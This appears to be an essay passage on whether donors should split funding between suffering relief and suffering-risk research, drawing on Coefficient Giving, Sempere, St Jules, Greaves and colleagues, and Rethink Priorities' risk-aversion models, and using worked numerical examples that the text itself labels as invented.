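Coefficient Giving's history illustrates the value of worldview diversification. It began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, whose first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. Berger, who wrote the letter, spent most of his time there on global health and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. If the funder had followed only his worldview in 2015, it would have had far less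 to build on when he changed his mind.

This is evidence that early grants can build capacity. It doesn't show whether that capacity has made an AI catastrophe less likely, which is harder to establish. Berger also chose the example knowing it had turned out well.

Coefficient Giving adds that working in several causes attracts people with different perspectives and lets them apply lessons from one area to another. Lessons about running an organisation probably carry over from malaria to AI, but skill at predicting results may not. Kahneman and Klein described expertise that transferred poorly between short-term and long-term judgements.

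### Who has reason to split

Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors, and those with more conviction in one worldview, may reasonably concentrate on a single area rather than diversify. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't think diversifying made sense even for an individual giving $100,000 a year. A gift of that size is too small to use up the good opportunities in a cause, and the donor has no teams to maintain.

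Coefficient Giving also rejects a common comparison with investing. Investors diversify partly because losing everything would be a disaster, but a philanthropist whose grants all fail doesn't face anything like bankruptcy. It concludes that philanthropists should "aim for maximum expected impact, not simply hedge our bets", and that they can take larger risks than investors can. This seems to conflict with the funder's willingness to fall short by every individual standard. The two positions are compatible only if worldviews really are incommensurable, because "maximum expected impact" then has a single meaning only within a worldview, not across worldviews.

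A donor with settled values might want to reduce suffering, whoever feels it and whenever, and doubt only the evidence about what works. Relief and suffering-risk research share that aim, so this donor can measure both in units of suffering. They may struggle to compare a hen's pain with a human's, but that difficulty also arises when choosing between relief projects. The argument from clashing values therefore gives them little reason to fund both.

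Part of the case for diversification still holds if the donor's doubts are about method. In 2018 Open Philanthropy pointed out that many people distrust basing unusual conclusions on speculation about the far future. A funder that deals with this distrust by assigning it a probability and calculating an expected value has already sided with the people who trust such calculations. A suffering-focused donor can be similarly torn between following their best estimate and funding only what people can check. They might split their money because they see no fair way to choose between the two rules.

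But a donor who accepts expected value, and is unsure only whether the research helps or backfires, has an ordinary doubt about facts. They can include it in the calculation as a probability, like the 3% and 2% in the first example, and fund whichever project comes out ahead. At $10,000 a year, they won't come close to using up the opportunities in either cause, so diminishing returns give them little reason to split their donations. Option value also gives them little reason to split, because they can easily switch to a different charity next year.

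### Where suffering risks fit

None of the four worldviews focuses on suffering risks. Global Catastrophic Risk is the closest match, since vast suffering would be "extraordinary harm". Like work on suffering risks, the Animal-Inclusive worldview includes concern for beings people tend to ignore, but its definition does not mention digital minds.

Suffering-risk work is an imperfect match for the catastrophic-risk worldview because people who hold that worldview also want to protect humanity's potential. In 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed judging long-term grants by whether they made civilisation more likely to become enlightened, empowered and robust. A grant that raised the odds of survival would usually do well by that measure, but a suffering-focused donor would also ask what the survivors might do to beings with no power. Open Philanthropy mentioned people who devote themselves to preventing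 a vast future filled with suffering, and called this "a much narrower target to hit" than reducing the odds of extinction. Suffering-risk projects would therefore have had to compete for long-term grants under a standard that wasn't written for them. Some can still get funded, and Coefficient Giving is among the Center on Long-Term Risk's funders.

A funder could instead treat the reduction of suffering risks as a fifth worldview. Under an equal split, this would give it 20% of the budget and cut each of the others from 25% to 20%. The two worldviews concerned with catastrophes would then have 40% between them, only because the categories had changed. A funder who allocates by credibility avoids this problem, at least in principle. If catastrophic risk as a whole deserves 25%, the two worldviews would share that 25%. Either way, someone has to judge how credible the suffering-focused worldview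 is.

### Sempere's objection to fixed budgets

Nuño Sempere, in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), considers a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year, however good that year's opportunities are. He uses greens and reds for units of benefit in two causes. In the first year, the funder chooses a grant that produces 10 greens over one of the same size that would produce 2 reds. It also chooses 3 reds over 5 greens. If both choices make sense, a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

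The next year, the green cause has fewer good projects and the red cause has more. To use up its green budget, the funder pays for 4 greens and turns down a grant of the same size that would have produced 4 reds. That makes sense only if a green is worth at least one red, which contradicts the first year's choices. Sempere shows this with coloured diagrams, and the numbers here are invented.

The funder loses something by being inconsistent. Suppose all the grants in the table cost the same, and the red cause lends its money to the green cause in the first year and gets it back in the second.

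| | Fixed budgets | With the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 reds | 5 greens |
| Year 2 | 4 greens | 4 reds |
| Total | 3 reds and 4 greens | 4 reds and 5 greens |

Both causes gain from the loan, so nobody needs to compare greens with reds to see that it is better than fixed budgets. The funder therefore can't defend fixed budgets by saying that the two are incommensurable. Something similar could happen with relief and suffering-risk research. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's theoretical work was short of people, and in such a year a fixed research budget might go to weak projects while outstanding relief work went unfunded.

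These trades are hard to find. Sempere thinks people can estimate benefits fairly well in global health, are only starting to in animal welfare, and can do so only very crudely in speculative long-term work, where a grant's true effect might be zero or negative. A funder who can't tell whether this year's research is worth 3 reds, 4 reds or −4 can't know whether a loan would help. Sempere recommends investing in better estimates, which he expects to cost less than $10 million out of a fortune of tens of billions. But reliable estimates for suffering-risk research may not be possible at any price.

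### Saving, bargaining and a single standard

One way to avoid the loss is to let each cause save. Under the 2018 plan, each bucket would have its own standard for when to spend and when to wait. In the example, the red cause could keep its first-year money and buy 4 reds in the second year, and the green cause could keep its second-year money until it could again buy 5 greens. The totals would be the same as with the loan, but the greens would arrive later, or perhaps never if good opportunities didn't return.

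Another reply is that worldviews can bargain, as if each were a person with a share of the money. Open Philanthropy suggested this five years before Sempere wrote. For instance, the long-term and near-term buckets might agree in advance that the long-term bucket would get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be above one level, and the near-term bucket would get extra if the risk was below another. Open Philanthropy also proposed that a worldview should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good when another could use the money to do a huge and unusual amount.

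Karnofsky's 2016 essay contains a version of this bargain that also explains why a rich funder might support causes it doesn't favour. In it, ten people with different values don't yet know which of them will become rich. The rich one will have ten units of money, and in any cause ten units achieve only twice as much as one. If the rich person spends everything on their own cause, each of the ten has a 1-in-10 chance of achieving 2 units of good by their own standards, or 0.2 on average. If they agree that the rich person will give one unit to each cause, everyone is certain of 1. The rich person then achieves half as much by their own standards as they could have, but all ten would have accepted the agreement before knowing who would be rich. A suffering-focused donor with little money benefits from such agreements, provided that the rich funder takes their worldview seriously.

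Sempere accepts that trading could fix the flaw, but considers it a hack because the exchange rates between worldviews would depend on arbitrary things, such as which side negotiated harder. He suspects that a funder would satisfy its preferences better by asking how much it values each outcome and maximising the total. That would be simpler, but it requires the common scale that believers in incommensurability say doesn't exist.

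There are also practical reasons to keep budgets fairly steady. Open Philanthropy had found that specialists plan better when they know roughly what next year's budget will be, and that comparing every grant with every grant in other causes was impractical. A funder might knowingly forgo some trades to avoid these problems.

Coefficient Giving's budgets are now far from fixed, as its AI spending shows. Within global health, it reasons much as Sempere would like. It increased its grant to GiveWell partly to bring the two organisations' minimum standards for cost-effectiveness closer together, since otherwise Coefficient Giving could do more good without spending more, by moving money to whichever had the higher standard. In his letter, Berger describes trying to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them, but he adds that the funder still faces some zero-sum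 choices between worldviews. Sempere's objection is strongest for those choices, though he says he knows little about how the funder makes them.

### One donor and the whole community

A community can have a balanced portfolio without each donor having one. If a hundred donors each give to only one cause, their combined money may be spread as widely as if each had divided it. Diminishing returns depend on the total a cause receives from all donors.

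Relief already receives far more money than suffering-risk research. The two organisations that work explicitly on suffering risks spend roughly $3 million a year between them. GiveWell had committed over $400 million by the middle of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Global health also has a deeper base of funders, including the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies, than many of Coefficient Giving's other fields, according to its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). Farm animals have fewer backers, but Fore's *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (2026) reported a surge of donations to that cause after a popular technology podcast. That $40 million is a hundred times what the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for.

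A donor who wants the community's funding to be balanced might therefore give only to the research, but balance doesn't have to mean equal amounts. Suppose again that quadrupling the money in a cause doubles the result, and that the community spends $1 billion on relief and $3 million on research. An extra dollar then does more good in research if the first million spent there does more than about 5.5% as much good as the first million spent on relief (√(3/1,000) ≈ 0.055). A donor with a small gift should give it all to research if they put the figure at 20%, and all to relief if they put it at 1%, even though in either case they want the community to fund both causes.

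The comparison also depends on what counts as suffering-risk research. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, hundreds of times what the two specialist organisations spend. If ordinary alignment work prevents vast suffering, the problem is much less neglected than the $3 million suggests. But if it makes near misses more likely, that spending could be a reason to fund research on how to avoid them.

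Option value matters more for the community than for the individual. If every donor moved to relief, a field of a few dozen people could disperse within a year or two, and anyone who later wanted its help would have to train new researchers. The extra money would make little difference to malaria programmes. This is a reason for some donors to keep funding the research even while they are unsure of it, provided they think it does more good than harm. If the research does harm on average, its neglect is fortunate, and donors who give because it is neglected make things worse.

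## Does funding both kinds of work lower the risk of doing harm?

A donor who fears that suffering-risk research will backfire may hope to make up for it by also funding relief. Whether this works depends on if relief is a hedge, meaning that it does well in the cases where the research does badly. An ice-cream seller who also sells umbrellas has a hedge, because a wet summer reduces ice-cream sales but increases umbrella sales. A seller who instead keeps half their savings in the bank also loses less in a wet summer, but only because they have put less money into ice cream.

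The good that relief does usually doesn't depend on how the research turns out. A malaria net protects a child about equally well whether a paper on AI conflict helps or does harm. Spending part of a budget on relief therefore leaves less money riding on the research, but the relief does no extra good if the research backfires.

### Making the gamble smaller

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of money spent on relief prevents 1 unit of suffering for certain. This ignores relief's uncertain side effects and assumes that returns don't diminish. A unit of money spent on research has a 55% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 45% chance of adding 10. On average, research prevents (0.55 × 10) − (0.45 × 10) = 1 unit, the same as relief. The table shows the results of splitting one unit of money between the two.

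| Share for research | If the research helps | If it backfires | Chance of net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | −10 | 45% |
| Half | 5.5 | −4.5 | 45% |
| One fifth | 2.8 | −1.2 | 45% |
| One eleventh | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An even split cuts the possible loss by more than half but leaves the chance of net harm at 45%. If the research gets a share *s* and backfires, the total is (1 − *s*) − 10*s* = 1 − 11*s*, which is below zero whenever *s* is more than one eleventh. The donor would have to give $1 million to relief for every $100,000 given to research to offset the damage.

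The share of funding that can go to research with no chance of net harm is even smaller when the stakes are larger. If a unit of research money could add 10,000 units of suffering, that share would be at most 1 in 10,001.

The donor could also toss a coin to decide where all the money goes, much as Thornley's mixed actions use a lottery. This lowers the chance of harm to 22.5%, but the possible loss is again 10. Splitting the money reduces the size of the loss instead, and the average is 1 either way.

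### Spreading money within research

Funding many research projects instead of one would lower the donor's risk of doing net harm, but a substantial risk would remain. Suppose the donor divides the whole budget equally among nine projects with independent results, each with a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm. The donor does net harm if five or more backfire, which has a probability of about 38%. Even with a hundred such projects, the probability of net harm would be about 13%, and a field with a few dozen researchers is too small to run a hundred independent projects.

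Spreading the money across projects works better when combined with relief. If the nine projects together get 47% of the budget and relief gets the rest, relief does just enough good to offset the damage when five projects backfire and four help. The portfolio then does net harm only if at least six projects backfire, and the probability of that is about 17%. If a single project got the same 47%, the probability of net harm would still be 45%.

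These figures depend heavily on the projects being independent. Nine papers might all be based on the assumption that making AI systems less malicious reduces suffering. If that assumption decides whether each paper helps or harms, either all nine will help or all nine will harm, and the chance of net harm stays at 45%. Funding several organisations gives little protection if their staff trained together and have the same view of the future.

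Spreading money across projects can also make net harm more likely. If each independent project had a 55% chance of backfiring, dividing the money among nine instead of funding one would raise the chance of net harm from 55% to 62%, because the share of projects that backfire tends to be closer to 55% in a larger group. A donor therefore needs some reason to think the typical project helps before spreading money across many.

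### What would gain when the research loses?

The research could also be paired with repair work or an opposing bet. Repair work does nothing if the research helps, but limits the damage if the research backfires. An opposing bet does harm if the research helps and a lot of good if the research backfires. All four holdings have the same average in this table of invented results.

| | Research helps (55%) | Research backfires (45%) | Average |
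|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Relief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair work | 0 | 2.22 | 1 |
| Opposing bet | −8 | 12 | 1 |

The opposing bet alone is more likely to do harm than the research alone, but splitting funding evenly between them prevents exactly 1 unit whatever happens. Repair work is a weaker hedge, though it still doubles the share of funding that research can get without any chance of net harm, from one eleventh to two elevenths.

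The right hedge depends on how the research might backfire. If the danger is a near miss, in which an AI has almost the right values, a donor could fund engineers to ensure that a reversed goal can't lead to deliberate suffering. If published work might give ideas to malicious people, the donor could fund ways of detecting and stopping them. Hospice care and malaria nets do not become more useful in either case. Most of the projects that would help are themselves work on suffering risks from AI, and they have the same lack of feedback.

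Campaigns for animals might be an exception. St Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, suggests that they may reduce suffering risks by widening moral concern. If research backfired by helping civilisation survive, and the survivors mistreated powerless beings, wider moral concern would be most valuable in that future, so the campaigns would be a hedge. But St Jules also lists near misses among the ways animal advocacy could increase suffering risks. An AI whose values refer to more kinds of minds could do more damage if those values were slightly wrong, and then the campaigns and the research would fail together. A donor needs to know which kind of backfire is more likely before treating the campaigns as a hedge, and someone who knew that could probably also improve the research.

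### Covering each possible harm

St Jules has a more general method for choosing a portfolio when each project might do harm. In the essay's example, a health programme helps people but may harm farmed animals, perhaps by increasing demand for meat, and its effect on wild animals is unclear. A second project helps farmed animals but may harm wild ones, and a third helps wild animals. A donor with ten units of money gives one to the health programme, four to the project for farmed animals and five to the project for wild animals. The expected effect on each group is then positive, even on the most pessimistic estimates the donor finds plausible. The method covers only expected harm, so the donor may still do harm in fact.

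A reader, Pagw, tried this with real charities in the comments on *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*. Pagw assumed that saving a life adds 60 years of human life, and that a person's diet might eventually keep ten farmed animals alive at any time, or 600 animal-years in total. The Humane League's campaigns were then estimated to spare hens 10 years in cages per dollar, and Pagw guessed that a year out of a cage was worth a tenth as much as preventing a year of farm life. On these figures, giving $600 to the campaigns would offset the harm to animals from saving one life. This was about a fifth of the cost of saving the life, so Pagw suggested giving $5 to a malaria charity for every $1 to the hen campaigns.

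St Jules liked the approach but doubted that the hedge would work. Hens die more often in cage-free systems, so without further reforms the campaigns might do harm on average in the short term. Pagw had also left out the descendants of the person saved, whose diets could affect more animals than that person's own. Anyone choosing a hedge also has to estimate its effects, and may be wrong about whether it does good or harm.

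Nicolas Macé raised a more basic objection in 2025. Suppose that each unit of money spent on a health project does, at worst, 1 unit of good for people and 3 units of harm to animals, while each unit spent on an animal project does at least 4 units of good for animals and has no effect on people. A donor who spends one unit on each does at least 1 unit of good for both groups, or 2 in total. Spending both units on the animal project would do at least 8. Macé showed that when the worst cases can be added up on one scale, any portfolio that is at least as good as doing nothing for every group must include at least one project that is at least as good as doing nothing overall. The donor could fund that project alone.

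St Jules accepted the proof and gave two replies. The first is that a donor may be unable to put benefits to humans and animals on one scale, and so can't add the worst cases together. This is of little help to someone who already counts all suffering in the same units. The second is that two projects may depend on the same unknown fact. Each might have an expected value anywhere from −1 to 2, but if one is always 1 minus the other, their total is always 1. Macé's proof doesn't cover this kind of hedge because the two worst cases can't happen together. St Jules thinks such exact cancellation is unrealistic, but hopes that real projects might offset each other well enough for the whole range of their combined expected value to be positive.

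### Fear of doing harm and fear of terrible outcomes

A donor who dislikes risk could care about the total amount of suffering, much as an investor cares about total wealth, or about the results of their own giving. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that people often confuse the two. In the paper's example, a donor chooses between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the gift cuts the chance of achieving nothing to 25%, if the two results are independent. That matters to a donor who fears wasting their money, but it hardly changes the range of possible outcomes for the world as a whole.

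A donor who fears bad results from their own work can even end up choosing worse prospects for everyone else. In one version of the paper's example, a coin toss determines how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world's value will be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may prefer A. But A gives the world an equal chance of ending at 10 or 20, and B gives it an equal chance of ending at 10 or 21, so nobody who cared only about the state of the world would choose A.

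The same conflict arises over harm. Suppose the world will score 10 on heads and 0 on tails if the donor does nothing, and a third option would change those scores to 0 on heads and 11 on tails. This option would improve the world's prospects from an even chance of 0 or 10 to an even chance of 0 or 11. But on heads the donor would make the world worse by 10, so a donor who counts their own harm double would refuse the option and leave the world with the worse prospects.

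Donors who each avoid risk can also achieve less in total. Greaves and colleagues describe two people who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to, say, a tenth of a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one will succeed. If each wants to be sure of helping, both choose the safe project and together they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four. The two risky projects hedge each other, but a person who looks only at their own results doesn't take that into account. The problem disappears if they care about the difference they make together, though it is then hard to say why they should count only the two of them.

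The paper concludes that this sort of caution isn't purely benevolent and may come from wanting one's own life to be meaningful, but it doesn't call the caution immoral. The wish to avoid harm is easier to defend than the wish to avoid failure, because many people think it is worse to cause suffering than to fail to prevent it. A donor who agrees has a moral reason to favour well-tested relief, but can't also claim that this choice gives the world the best prospects.

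Someone who fears terrible total outcomes may spend money very differently. Greaves and colleagues imagine a woman who can befriend politicians before an election but can do good only through those who win. If she wants to be sure of having some influence, she should befriend both parties. If she mainly wants to avoid a bad future for the country, she has reason to concentrate on the party that would govern worse, since her influence would be most useful if that party won. Suffering-risk research has a similar appeal, because it is meant to help most in the worst futures.

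### How the best split changes

To see how much the first kind of caution matters, suppose a donor counts each unit of net harm from their giving as *k* units. Research still adds 10 units of suffering when it backfires, with probability *q*, and prevents *m* units on average. Giving it up to one eleventh of the budget can't cause net harm, so up to that point the donor only needs *m* to be above 1, the value of relief. Going further is worthwhile only if

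*m* − 1 > 11*q*(*k* − 1).

The left side is the average gain from giving one more unit of money to research instead of relief, and the right side is the extra weight the donor gives to the harm that unit might do. The last three columns of the table show the best share of the money to give to research.

| Chance of backfire | Benefit if it helps | Average | Harm counts once | Harm counts double | Harm counts four times |
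|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | None | None | None |
| 45% | 10 | 1 | Any | Up to 1/11 | Up to 1/11 |
| 40% | 10 | 2 | All | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| 20% | 10 | 6 | All | All | 1/11 |
| 45% | 20 | 6.5 | All | All | 1/11 |
| 45% | 60 | 28.5 | All | All | All |

A mixture is the single best choice only for a donor who thinks research is better than relief on average but gives substantial extra weight to harm. The best share for research jumps from one eleventh to the whole budget because the extra weight applies only to net harm. If the donor's discomfort grew gradually with the size of the gamble, the best share would change gradually too. A donor who refuses to accept any chance of net harm should keep research at one eleventh even in the last row.

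A donor who fears terrible outcomes has to include the catastrophe itself in the calculation. Suppose it has a 10% chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of suffering. A unit of research money lowers that chance to 9% if the research helps and raises it to 11% if it backfires. Either way, expected suffering changes by 10 units, the same as before. With a 45% chance of backfire, the overall chance of catastrophe is (0.55 × 9%) + (0.45 × 11%) = 9.9%.

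If the donor gives suffering double weight in a world where the catastrophe happens, relief is worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.1 and research is worth 0.001 × 1,000 × 2 = 2. This donor should give everything to the research, despite its 45% chance of backfiring, and should do so until that chance reaches about 47%. As the weight grows, this limit rises towards 49.5%. Fear of the worst outcomes can therefore justify funding research that only just helps on average, but it also strengthens the case against research that makes the catastrophe more likely on average.

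This version of the example also shows that "a 45% chance of harm" can mean two things. The research has a 45% chance of making the catastrophe more likely, but only a 0.45% chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened. If the research's effect is proportional to its funding, an even split cuts the second figure to about 0.23%, and giving the research one eleventh of the money cuts it to about 0.04%. If the research did cause a catastrophe, no realistic amount of relief would make up for the damage. Funding both therefore lowers the chance of causing a catastrophe in proportion to the money taken away from research, but can't eliminate it while any research is funded.

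### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Rethink Priorities studies how to compare charitable causes. In its paper *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy compared real and hypothetical projects under several attitudes to risk, including a risky project to prevent a global catastrophe and a cautious one with a smaller expected benefit and less chance of backfiring. The table shows results assuming the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores are powers of ten per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good and −3 means more than 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

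| | Average value | Averse to causing or failing to prevent catastrophes | Averse to raising or failing to lower their probability | Averse to the worst states of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky catastrophe project | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Cautious catastrophe project | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor who gives credit only for catastrophes actually prevented would consider the cautious project harmful, while one who gives credit for making them less likely would consider it excellent. Risk aversion doesn't have to be extreme to rule out catastrophe work. Someone choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000 would save more lives in expectation by taking the gamble if that chance was above 1%. In one of Duffy's models, someone who would take that gamble only if the chance was at least 3%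 would reject every catastrophe project in the comparison.

The risky project still ranks first in the last column, which supports the idea that donors who fear terrible outcomes have more reason to fund speculative work. But the project's score falls from 4 to −4 if the donor is also strongly averse to relying on uncertain probabilities. Cage-free campaigns do well in every column, partly because so many hens are probably suffering already. A donor who fears the worst states of the world may therefore count present-day farms among them, and can also see whether money spent there is working.

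Duffy's results don't directly rank suffering-risk research. The catastrophes in the model destroy the value of the future, and Rethink Priorities left future suffering for later versions. The estimates also compare small donations one at a time and don't measure whether any project would offset another's losses.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Its model combined 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and weight on the future, and assumed a budget of $200 million. A commenter put the share for animal welfare at 46%. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share partly to the number of animals and the low cost of helping them, and partly to results that are easier to observe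 than those of catastrophe work. It also reports that attitudes to risk and cluelessness affect how the money is divided at least as much as cost-effectiveness does.

Caring more about the far future can make a cautious donor less willing to fund work intended to protect it. A staff member explained under the launch announcement that someone whose worldview is highly risk-averse and puts even a 1% weight on effects more than 500 years away might avoid some catastrophe funds. If a fund is likely enough to raise the risk of extinction, the possible harm to the distant future outweighs the hoped-for benefit.

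Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that when a fund becomes less effective as it grows, the model doesn't distinguish whether the extra projects are less likely to succeed or more likely to do harm. In the running example, the average value of research would fall from 1 to 0 if a tenth of all projects went from helping to having no effect, leaving 45% that help and 45% that harm. It would also fall to 0 if half helped and half harmed. A donor who wants to avoid doing harm should prefer the first case, but the model treats the two the same.

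Rethink Priorities also warns that one bad grant can damage related work, especially in AI policy, where many groups are trying to influence the same governments. As with the nine projects that share one mistake, the risks are linked, and the model captures such links only partially. Webster writes in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund has distributed a little over $700,000 so far. None of the funds it launched with specialises in suffering risks, though Rethink Priorities intends to assess Macroscopic Ventures, which supports the Center on Long-Term Risk. The fund spreads its money because its worldviews conflict and because each recipient can use only a limited amount. Its donors support a broad mixture of work, but would have to look elsewhere for estimates of which projects do best when others backfire.
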